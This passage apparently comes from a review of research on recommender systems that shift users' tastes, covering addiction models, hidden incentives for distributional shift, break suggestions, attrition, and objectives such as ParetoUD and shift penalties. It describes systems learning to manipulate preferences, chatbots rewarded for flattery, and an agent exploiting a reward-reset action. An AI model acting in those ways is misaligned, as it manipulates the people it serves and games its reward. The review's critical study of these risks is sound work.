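The economic theory assumes that the person foresees these effects and chooses the best plan for her whole life, given how much she cares about the future. If she does, even heavy use may be what she prefers overall. But if she underestimates how the stock will build up, her choices are a poor guide to her interests.

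### Fitting the addiction model to short videos

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied this theory to logs of short-video viewing. One dataset has about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. The other, from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, covers 1,411 people and 3,327 videos. The researchers fitted the equation

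preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT + error.

C is the logarithm of one plus the time spent on the current video, and T is a discounted sum of the same quantity for earlier videos in the session. A positive w means that earlier viewing makes current viewing more valuable (reinforcement). The preference score is the predicted probability of clicking plus the share of the video that the person watched.

The average w was above zero in both datasets. The researchers interpret the ratio a/b as the duration of addiction and estimate it at 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for Kuaishou. Fitted curves of preference against viewing time rose at first and then fell, and the researchers call these phases addiction and recovery. The rising phase lasted up to 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video on a platform that mixes the two, and was almost absent on a shopping site.

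These estimates are weak evidence of addiction. The equation has no term for the stock alone, like the −6S in the example above, so it can't be used to test whether past viewing lowers enjoyment. The stock also restarts from zero in each session, so the model can't capture a habit that builds up over weeks. A response that rises for a few minutes and then falls could equally come from someone warming up to an activity and then tiring of it.

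The stock hardly accumulates even within a session. The researchers set the discount so that only a tenth of the weight carries over from one video to the next. With equal viewing times, a single video makes up about 90% of the stock. That video would be the latest one under the economic equation, but it is the first one under the formula as printed, which discounts by position in the session.

Viewing time is also on both sides of the equation, in C and in the share watched, so part of the relationship is arithmetic. A person in the mood for videos will watch more of both the early and the later ones, which can make w positive even if the early videos had no effect on her. The main text reports how much the coefficients varied between samples, but not how much of the variation in preference the equation explains.

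Xu and colleagues count anyone with a positive w as an addicted user and conclude that young people are more susceptible. But the shares they report for the three age groups, 35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0%, add up to 100%, so they appear to be each group's share of addicted users. Comparing susceptibility would also require the age distribution of all users.

The researchers then trained a language model, AddictSim, to simulate viewers, using the fitted equation as its reward. Its average error in predicting total viewing time per session was 11% to 12% lower than that of the next best training method. For single videos, the improvement was about 3%. When the researchers reordered each session to make less common categories more prominent, the simulated viewers' addiction peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative.

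No person watched the reordered videos, and the same equation was used to train the simulator and to score the result. The test therefore can't show whether diversity reduces compulsive viewing, though it may well do so. Xu and colleagues also point out that a platform could use the same tool for growth, by scheduling videos so that adults keep coming back without burning out.

### Learning systems that find the strategy

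A designer might try to prevent a system from cultivating tastes by training it only on immediate responses. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliably this works. Its simplest test is a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current and previous actions. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current-round reward should never cooperate.

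Under ordinary training on immediate rewards, the agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still trained on immediate rewards, but the selection step favoured those that happened to be benefiting from earlier cooperation.

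The example of the viewer with two kinds of video shows how this could happen in a company. From round five on, a service that has shown only A gets a higher response per round than one that has shown only B. If a company ran both versions side by side and kept the one with the higher response in round ten, it would keep the version that had cultivated a taste for A, even though neither version had been given the goal of changing viewers' tastes.

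The same behaviour can arise without selection between learners. Krueger and colleagues also trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its actions, it usually cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. Its estimate of the current action's value therefore included a benefit that came from the previous action.

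The researchers next simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which article a user will click. Showing a user an article at the top always increased that type of user's interest in the article's topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster, typically until a single type remained. This extra influence appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and below that level population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

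The experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows that the choice of training method can determine how much a system exploits this kind of drift, even when its objective stays the same. It doesn't show that news articles change people this way, because, as they stress, they built the drift into the simulation. They also tried rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests, but not in the news simulation.

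A recommender designed to count future rewards can learn to change users' preferences. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a 2021 paper by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with users' political preferences. The result depended on the assumption that seeing opposing views makes people more polarized, which a 2018 field study by Bail and co-authors had found on social media. Sparr's own simulations explicitly reward agents for changing users' opinions, but Sparr says they are not meant to prove such manipulation is happening.

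### Evidence from real users

All of these experiments with learning systems used simulated users. They show that an algorithm will learn to exploit changes in users' tastes to increase its reward if the simulator makes that possible. Different evidence is needed to establish whether this is possible with real people, and how large an effect a recommender could have.

Some of the evidence comes from logs. According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2014 study by Nguyen and co-authors found that the films MovieLens recommended to people, and the films those people engaged with, became less diverse over time. Changing tastes would explain this, but so would a recommender that gradually learned what each person had liked all along. A 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy and co-authors tried to separate the influence of people's own choices from that of the algorithm, and found that people's choices contributed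 more to echo chambers.

Curmei and colleagues cite audits from 2022 or earlier in which recommended content was more diverse than what people chose for themselves. In these audits, real systems also didn't produce the strong polarization that theoretical models predict. The drift in those models may be too strong, or the models may leave out things that counteract it, such as friends, other media and boredom. Content audits can't rule out smaller changes in taste, because they record what a system showed, not what people would have wanted without it.

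## Whether satiation limits over-exposure

Boredom might keep a recommender from over-exposing people to an item, even without an outside limit. If people respond less to what they have seen too often, a system rewarded for their responses gets less reward when it repeats itself, so it should vary what it shows or give people a break. The satiation models support only part of this argument. The rest depends on what the system can do instead of repeating an item.

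### What the models support

Satiation models assume that a listener's response to a genre falls as she hears more of it. It follows mathematically that a system maximizing total response will switch away from a genre she has heard a lot of if another would get a high enough response. Satiation can therefore limit how much jazz she hears. This doesn't imply that she will hear less music overall, and the models mostly imply otherwise.

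In the earlier rebounding bandit example, satiation changes the order of the songs without reducing how many the service plays. A rested genre gives a reward of 10, and continuous play lowers it to 6. Rotating three such genres gives an average reward of 9.43 per song. If the service could also play nothing, for a reward of zero, skipping one song would lose 9.43 and raise later rewards by only 0.57 in total, so the service still plays a song in every round.

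A service with only one genre doesn't rest either. Playing nothing for a round loses 6 and raises later rewards by 4. In general, if continuous play lowers the reward by L, skipping a round raises later rewards by L, so skipping increases the total reward only when L is more than half of the rested reward. A greedy service ignores later rewards, so it would stop only if the next reward were negative, which can't happen when the reward is the chance that a listener finishes a song.

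Satiation limits exposure even less when the system times its showings well. The best schedules for recharging arms bring an item back once enough of the response has recovered. If a viewer needs a day to recover from an advertisement, the system can show it to her every day for years without her response declining. Whether this is too much exposure depends on the advertisement's other effects on her, which the reward doesn't measure.

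Most bandit models also leave out silence, because the system must choose an arm in every round. The health trials described earlier are an exception, because people sometimes stand up without a prompt, so "no message" earns its own reward. A music service normally earns nothing from silence. But if a penalty were subtracted from its reward for each song, any penalty above 2 would make an occasional rest worthwhile with one genre, because the service would give up less than 4 by skipping a song.

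### Breaks that bring people back

A service has a better reason to suggest a rest if people who rest come back more often. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a person with a visit rate v and an interest z between 0 and 1. Good recommendations make her visit more often, but less so when her interest is low, and each item she consumes uses up some interest. The service answers a share p of her visits with a prompt to take a break. The two quantities then change at the rates

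dv/dt = v(βz(1 − p) − α)

dz/dt = z(g(1 − z) − kv(1 − p)).

Here β is how strongly the recommendations attract users, α is how fast the habit of visiting fades, g is how fast interest recovers, and k is how much interest each item uses up. Ecologists use equations of this form for predators and prey, which here correspond to visits and interest. Visits depend on interest, so a service that uses up too much of it ends up with fewer visits.

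Over time, the visit rate settles at

(g/k) · 1/(1 − p) · (1 − α/(β(1 − p))),

or at zero if this is negative. The rate is highest at p = 1 − 2α/β. If β is less than twice α, the best share of breaks is zero, so the service suggests breaks only to people whom its recommendations draw in strongly. The table shows the case where β is four times α, with g/k set to 100 visits a month.

| Share of visits answered with a break | Visits per month | Items shown per month | Interest |
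|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 89 | 67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 94 | 38 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

How much breaks benefit the service depends on what it counts. Saig and Rosenfeld maximize the rate of interactions, including visits that end in a break prompt. By that measure, the best policy suggests a break on half of visits. But every increase in breaks reduces the number of items shown, so a service that earns money per item would suggest none.

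To set the share for each person, the service tries a few break rates on small groups of users and learns to predict how often each user would visit at each rate. It then fits the curve above to those predictions and chooses the share at the curve's highest point. In simulations based on a million MovieLens ratings, this raised engagement by 5.98% compared with never suggesting a break. A simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold, lowered engagement when the threshold was slightly too low.

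The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same model, so the gain doesn't show that real people would visit more. Saig and Rosenfeld also assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being. Without that assumption, the best break rate is just the one that produces the most visits, so a person who would rather visit 20 times a month gets a schedule designed to bring her back 100 times.

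### When people can leave

People may leave a system for good if it displeases them, which is another reason for restraint. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models a user who clicks on a recommended item with probability P. If she doesn't click, she leaves for good with probability Λ. Both probabilities depend on the item's category.

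She therefore leaves after any given item with probability Λ(1 − P), and stays for 1/(Λ(1 − P)) items on average. If all users are alike, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P)),

which is the expected number of clicks before she leaves. Suppose users click on 60% of celebrity news and leave after half of the items they don't click on. They click on 50% of science news, but leave after only a fifth of their misses. Celebrity news earns 3 clicks per user and science news earns 5. A greedy service would choose celebrity news and lose its users twice as fast.

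In this example, what keeps users also serves them, provided that a click means the user got something she wanted. The formula also implies a less welcome incentive for the service to reduce Λ. Halving Λ doubles the expected number of clicks, whether users leave less often because they mind the misses less or because the service has made its accounts hard to close. The model treats Λ as fixed, so this is an inference about what a service could do if it controlled Λ.

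When users differ, keeping the most engaged ones can mean driving others away. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a service that knows the tastes of each type of user but can't tell which type a new user is. A user leaves at the first item she dislikes. In the paper's example, the service has two equally common types of user and two categories of items.

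| Category shown throughout | Chance of a like, type 1 | Chance of a like, type 2 | Expected likes, type 1 | Expected likes, type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 0.95 | 0.10 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Second category | 0.79 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Keinan and Ben-Porat define social welfare as the average number of likes. By that definition, the best policy is to show everyone the first category, which more than doubles the average, although nine in ten type 2 users leave after one item. A definition that gave weight to the worst-off users would favour the second category. The service can't try the first category and switch if a user dislikes it, because she will already have left.

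The risk that users will leave doesn't ensure variety either. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that with two types of user, two categories and users who leave after the first miss, at least one optimal policy switches category at most once. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, for a broad class of cases with more types and categories, the optimal policy eventually recommends a single category forever. Both models fix the chance of a click or like for each type and category, so users never tire of a category. Adding satiation would give the service a reason to mix categories, but also to space them so that users stay longer.

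### When a tired person keeps watching

Satiation can limit exposure only if tired people respond less or leave. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people who keep watching after they have stopped getting anything out of it. Each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough, which happens with probability p, called the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The paper assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what the person really wants.

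After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. While interested, she gets an average value v from each item, and she always gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. She therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Her expected session length and net benefit are

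session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees this and stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, more tempting content has the following effect:

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Items she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
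| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

If a service made its content steadily more tempting, a user's sessions would become 50% longer while her benefit from them disappeared. Then she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how tempting the content is) varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero net benefit. This happens even if the service's operators mean well and use session length only because they can't observe her benefit.

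The person in this model does become satiated. In a variant closer to the satiation models, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. After a certain number of items, her reflective self will leave at the next opportunity, but that opportunity comes only when an item fails to tempt her. Until then, satiation reduces the value she gets from each item but doesn't end the session.

Breaks work differently in this model than in Saig and Rosenfeld's. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low value and low moreishness that doesn't satisfy the person's interest, and they prove that a random mixture of content behaves like its average. Suppose p is 0.8, and the service replaces one item in ten with a break that has no value or moreishness and doesn't satisfy any interest. The net benefit rises from 1 to 1.3, and the session shortens from 14 items to 13.7, including breaks.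 Replacing one item in five lowers the net benefit to 0.7 and lengthens the session to 14.3 items, because the breaks take up time too. Of these three options, a service that maximizes session length would therefore choose to replace one item in five, which is the worst for the user. If it counted only the items of content, it would add no breaks.

Engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, because more tempting content may also be better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length comes close to maximizing benefit if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same average value. When the two goals conflict, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter if one short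 video would have been enough.

The service can't tell from session length alone which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

### What it takes to steer the system

People can also try to change what the system shows them by refusing some of it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how patient they must be for this to succeed. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. One kind of item is tempting and holds every user for longer, while the other is more rewarding for some users. The system maximizes time spent, so it favors the tempting kind.

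Suppose a user gets a reward of 8 from tempting items and 10 from the others. If she opens everything, the system has no reason to change, and she gets 8 each time. If she refuses a tempting item, she gets nothing now but may receive better items from then on. When users who prefer the tempting items dominate the system's default choice, refusing is worthwhile only if the number of steps she plans ahead is greater than

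r(good) / (r(good) − r(tempting)),

where r is her reward from each kind of item. In the example, this is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. If the tempting items gave her 9, it would be 10 steps. Someone who looks less far ahead opens every tempting item, and the system learns to keep supplying them.

Shirali finds that this becomes easier if the user can press a button that takes a little effort and gives her nothing. Pressing it signals that she dislikes the tempting items, even if she still opens some of them. If tempting items hold her for twice as long as the others and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the necessary horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

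Shirali's model keeps rewards fixed, so the effect of satiation can only be inferred from its formula. If the user tired of tempting items until their reward fell to 5, refusing them would benefit her if she planned more than two steps ahead. If the system rotated its tempting items, their reward would stay near 8, and she would have to plan about five steps ahead to benefit from refusing.

Users may well need more patience than the formula predicts. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item is for them, and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. In practice, users may have to discover their own preferences, and the system might misread their refusals.

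### An artificial agent that can satisfy itself

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies satiation in an artificial agent instead of a user. The agent has needs that grow over time, and it earns a reward for relieving them. Such a reward might seem safe from exploitation, because a satisfied agent has little left to gain. To test this, Metoyer gave the agent an easy action that reset all its needs to zero and measured whether it still learned its task.

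The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It has three needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The drive D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's satiation reward is the fall in its drive, so it loses reward when its drive rises.

This design caps the total satiation reward. If Dₜ is the drive after t steps, the rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

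(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

When the rewards are added up, every drive between the first and the last cancels out, leaving D₀ − D_T. D_T is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀ = 0.75. The proof also holds for the reset action, which only sets the next drive to zero. An agent can press reset repeatedly, but between presses it loses as much reward as it will gain from the next one. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise the cap, because each drive in between then lowers the total slightly.

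Reaching the goal earns a separate reward of up to 1. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 80 runs with the reset action and 80 matching runs without it. Agents solved the task in 2 runs with the action and 71 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents did not learn the best policy, which was to press reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Metoyer found the shortest solutions for 200 layouts of the first task and calculated the discounted return from solving each one with one or two resets along the way. Even on the worst layout, the return was 1.46. An episode that misses the goal earns at most 0.75 in total, and the trained agents earned about 0.7.

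The agents' choices stayed close to random, and in half of the settings they pressed reset less often than chance, so they had not become fixated on the reset action either. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already keeps its needs low, and so collects nearly all the reward the cap allows. The frequent small rewards from resetting may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation.

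Penalizing resets solved the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried it. Agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs when resetting carried no penalty, in 3 when the penalty was 0.01, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Even with the 0.1 penalty, they learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low and that only about 3 runs would succeed.

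The study is a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm, PPO, in essentially one configuration on two small gridworlds. Metoyer did not vary the setting that controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed close to random. Metoyer calculated the best possible returns after the experiments, assuming that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a small part of it. The cap is a theorem and doesn't depend on the experiments or this calculation. It limits how much reward an agent can gain by satisfying itself, but not how much of its time it spends doing so.

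## Objectives and constraints for systems that can change tastes

A service with a model of how its recommendations change a viewer's tastes can use it to leave those tastes alone or to change them in its own favour, depending on the objective it sets. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that such models add little to anyone's power to influence people, because a company that wants a particular change can simply reward its system for producing it. Avoiding unwanted changes is harder, because someone has to decide which changes are unwanted.

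### Which taste keeps the score

In the earlier example of a viewer with a taste x for A videos, A earns 10x, B earns 6(1 − x), and each showing moves x by 0.1 towards the kind of video shown. She starts at 0.3. The earlier totals scored each video by her taste at the moment she watched it, but we could also use her taste at the start or at the end. Over seven rounds, the totals are as follows:

| Plan | Scored by initial taste | Scored by current taste | Scored by final taste |
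|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 21 | 42 | 70 |
| B only | 29.4 | 38.4 | 42 |

B is better by her initial taste, and A is better by the other two. Each plan would lead her to favor it and score the other at 0. She would score the A plan at 70 after seven A videos, and the B plan at 42 after seven B videos.

Carroll and colleagues describe such problems as dynamic-reward Markov decision processes, or DR-MDPs. A DR-MDP has states and actions like an ordinary decision process, plus a set of possible tastes and a separate reward function R_θ for each taste θ. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state and taste, given the current state, taste and action. Strictly, θ covers everything in a person's mind that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Earlier models already included tastes in the state, which lets a system predict them but doesn't determine which R_θ should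 score a given video.

A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every taste the person could come to have. The example is ambiguous because a viewer with x above 0.375 would want only A, and one with x below 0.375 would want only B. Mathematics alone can't determine which taste to follow. Most people would probably favour the viewer's initial taste if A were conspiracy videos and B were cookery, but many would favour her final taste if A were a language course and B were celebrity gossip, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

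### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the viewer over seven rounds, assuming that her taste would stay at 0.3 if the service showed her nothing.

| Objective | Taste that scores each video | What the service shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste when she watches it | Only A |
| Final reward | Her taste after the last round | Only A |
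| Initial reward | Her taste before the first round | Only B |
| Natural-shifts reward | The taste she would have had by then without the service | Only B |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste when she watches it, provided her tastes evolve as they would have without the service | Nothing until the last round |
| Myopic reward | Her current taste, looking one round ahead | Only B |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer considers correct | Only A if that taste is above 0.375, only B if it is below |
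| ParetoUD | Every taste she could reach, each compared with inaction | Depends on what showing nothing is worth to her |

Recommenders that maximize total clicks over time use something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposures at +100. The total reward from converting him is therefore positive from the third round onward. Carroll and colleagues also consider systems that can permanently switch a person from one taste to another. They prove that if the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

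The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But final reward gives the system even more reason to influence them. Once Bob is a believer, he would rate the first exposure at +100 too, so even a system with a horizon of one round would convert him. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers, where flattery can raise the rating.

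Under initial reward, a change in taste can't raise the score, but the system may still act to keep existing tastes in place. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his tastes, it will keep showing them to him and draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again later may not help, because he would repeat the preference that the system has preserved. Initial reward can also change tastes as a side effect. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that scores by his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now rates every round of it at −10.

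Natural-shifts reward reduces lock-in by letting the standard change as the person's tastes would have changed without the system. If friends would have raised the viewer's taste for A by 0.05 a round, the service would show B for two rounds and then switch to A. But the service gets no credit for introducing her to something she would never have discovered alone. The reward also fails the poet, whose ambition would have stayed the same without the system.

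The constrained objective rules out any influence on the viewer's taste. Every video changes that taste, so the service has to show nothing until the last round, when a change comes too late to violate the constraint. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, this objective allows only inaction.

A myopic objective removes the reward for shaping future tastes, but the service can still change them by accident, as it does when it shows this viewer only B. A longer horizon is sometimes safer. Clickbait gets the next click but reduces the user's trust, and a myopic objective leaves out that later loss. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk in which avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets the system influence users slowly and be rewarded for it, so no horizon is safe in general.

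Privileged reward might use what the viewer would want if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. It works well if the designer chooses the right taste, but choosing it is the original problem. Even satisfying a well-chosen taste can change the person, as in the poet's case.

### Acting only when every taste agrees

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π passes the UD test if

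expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every reachable taste θ.

The system picks a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better under one taste and at least as good under all the others.

How much this protects the viewer depends on what she could do instead of watching. Suppose the horizon is ten rounds, so that her taste could reach any level from 0 to 1. If a round without a video is worth nothing to her, every plan passes, including ten A videos in a row. If such a round is worth 2 whatever her taste, inaction is worth 20 in total. At x = 1 only A has value, so a plan that fills every round needs at least two A videos to pass. At x = 0 only B has value, so the plan also needs at least four B videos. A plan that fills every round must therefore have between two and six A videos, which excludes both one-sided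 plans. If a round without a video is worth 5, no plan with any videos passes.

The test limits what the service shows in total, but not how far her taste moves along the way. For example, six A videos followed by four B videos would move her taste from 0.3 up to 0.9 and then down to 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that because inaction always satisfies the criterion, following it would often mean doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that if none of a system's possible actions is unambiguously good, its designers should reconsider whether to build it. This is reasonable for a new system but gives little guidance for a service that millions of people already use.

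### Learning and penalizing shifts

The eight objectives assume that the system knows people's tastes and how they change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning both from logs before a company deploys a new recommender. The logs record the items each user saw in each round and which one she chose.

A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over her next tastes. A fixed formula, called the choice model, converts those tastes into the probability that she chooses each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The training data don't include anyone's true tastes, so the network's estimates depend on the choice model being roughly right.

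To test a new recommender, the researchers have it choose a list. They then simulate the user's choice from that list, add the list and the choice to her history, and repeat. They average many such runs to predict how her tastes would change.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" treats a few changes in taste as trustworthy, calls them "safe shifts", and penalizes departures from them, without trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur with a recommender that picks at random, called the "natural preference shift". The tastes of someone who could see and consider all the content would be a better baseline, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

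One way to measure the distance from a safe shift is to score the items the user chose under her actual tastes, then subtract the score of the same items under the safe tastes. If the safe taste in the viewer example stays at 0.3, the distance is 42 − 21 = 21 for A only and 38.4 − 29.4 = 9 for B only.

The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of each distance from engagement. If E is the score by current tastes, I by initial tastes and N by the tastes a random feed would produce, then multiples of one third give

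E − (E − I)/3 − (E − N)/3 = (E + I + N)/3.

Penalizing the two distances is therefore the same as averaging the three scores.

The penalty can delay the cultivation of tastes without preventing it. Suppose both safe tastes stay at 0.3. Over seven rounds, the three scores add up to 97.2 for showing only B, compared with 84 for showing only A. But once the viewer's taste has fully adjusted, each A video adds 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 and each B video adds only 6 + 4.2 + 4.2 = 14.4. From 16 rounds on, showing only A gives the higher total again. To prevent this at every horizon, the two safe scores would need at least 77% of the weight instead of two thirds.

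### The simulated experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with tastes and items both represented as directions on a circle. A user values an item more the closer it is to her taste. Tastes gradually change to suit the content a user expects to see, following a model from economics. Most users start near 130 degrees. They choose more predictably when their tastes are near 80 degrees, and much more so near 270 degrees, so a recommender gains the most by moving them to 270. With a random feed, most users drift towards 80 degrees instead.

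The researchers trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty. The table shows average total scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and judged with full knowledge of how those users' tastes change.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
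| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items would have scored about zero under users' initial tastes. The penalty kept tastes much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues say it lowered engagement slightly, but engagement was 30% lower (5.28 rather than 7.49), which a company probably wouldn't consider slight. The highest sum is also weak evidence of success by itself, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it.

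In practice, a company would have to train and judge the recommender with the learned model of its users. The penalty still worked in this case. Judged by true tastes, the long-horizon recommender had a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly and was nearly right about the safe one, but its estimate for the manipulative one, trained without the penalty, was more than twice the true value.

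The test conditions also favoured the method. The logs contained 10,000 sessions, and in half of them the recommender showed a random selection 80% of the time, so the model had plenty of data close to the random baseline. Few commercial services would have such logs. The researchers also tried a choice model that was somewhat wrong. The estimates remained good, but larger errors in the choice model made them worse. They point out that a bad choice model also predicts choices less well, which a company can check. But different tastes can produce the same choices, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred tastes are correct.

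A random recommender isn't neutral either. If 80% of the catalogue is A, random picks raise the viewer's taste for A by an average of 0.06 a round until it nears the maximum, so the "natural" shift depends on what the company stocks. Carroll and colleagues present the random baseline as an approximation to having no recommender, and accept that their list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless changes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find penalizing the wrong kinds of shift promising but the random baseline unsatisfactory. In their view, it can't distinguish changes people welcome from changes they don't.

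### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes another safeguard. As Ashton and Franklin describe it, the method identifies the causal path through which a system can change preferences, and stops the system from using that path to reach its goal. For instance, the service could score videos by the taste the viewer would have had without the service. Carroll and colleagues therefore group this work with natural-shifts reward.

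Using a natural taste of 0.3, the service would always count an A video as 3 and a B video as 4.2, however much her actual taste had changed. It would gain nothing by changing her taste, but it would still show only B and, like the myopic service, end her taste for A as a side effect.

Ignoring her actual taste can also make the service worse for her. Suppose B videos put her off B, so that each one raises x by 0.1. After seven of them she would get nothing from B, but the service would still count each one as 4.2 and keep showing them. A penalty on shifts could discourage this, because it counts her current taste as well. The method also relies on a correct causal model, since a designer can't block a path that the model leaves out.

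### Limits on the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose a limit on it. They compare a person's expected tastes under the system's policy with her expected tastes under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two in round t, the system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max in every round.

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δ_max caps how far taste can move from its baseline. In the viewer example, a baseline of 0.3 and a cap of 0.2 would keep her taste between 0.1 and 0.5. The service's best long-run policy would then be to alternate A at x = 0.4 with B at x = 0.5, for an average reward of 3.5 a round, measured by her current taste. Without the cap, the average could reach 10. Alternating uses 0.15 of the budget per round, so a budget of 3 would last about 20 rounds.

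Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the shift in a single step, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, however long the change took. If δ_max were 0.2, the formula would allow a sudden jump of 0.2 but stop a drift of 0.01 a round after 20 rounds. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the distance grows from one round to the next.

Comparing expected tastes also misses some large changes. Suppose a viewer's taste starts at 0.5, and a policy is equally likely to move it to 0 or to 1. Her expected taste is still 0.5, so the formula gives an influence of zero, although her taste is certain to end up at an extreme. Averaging the distance over the possible outcomes, instead of averaging the tastes first, would detect the change.

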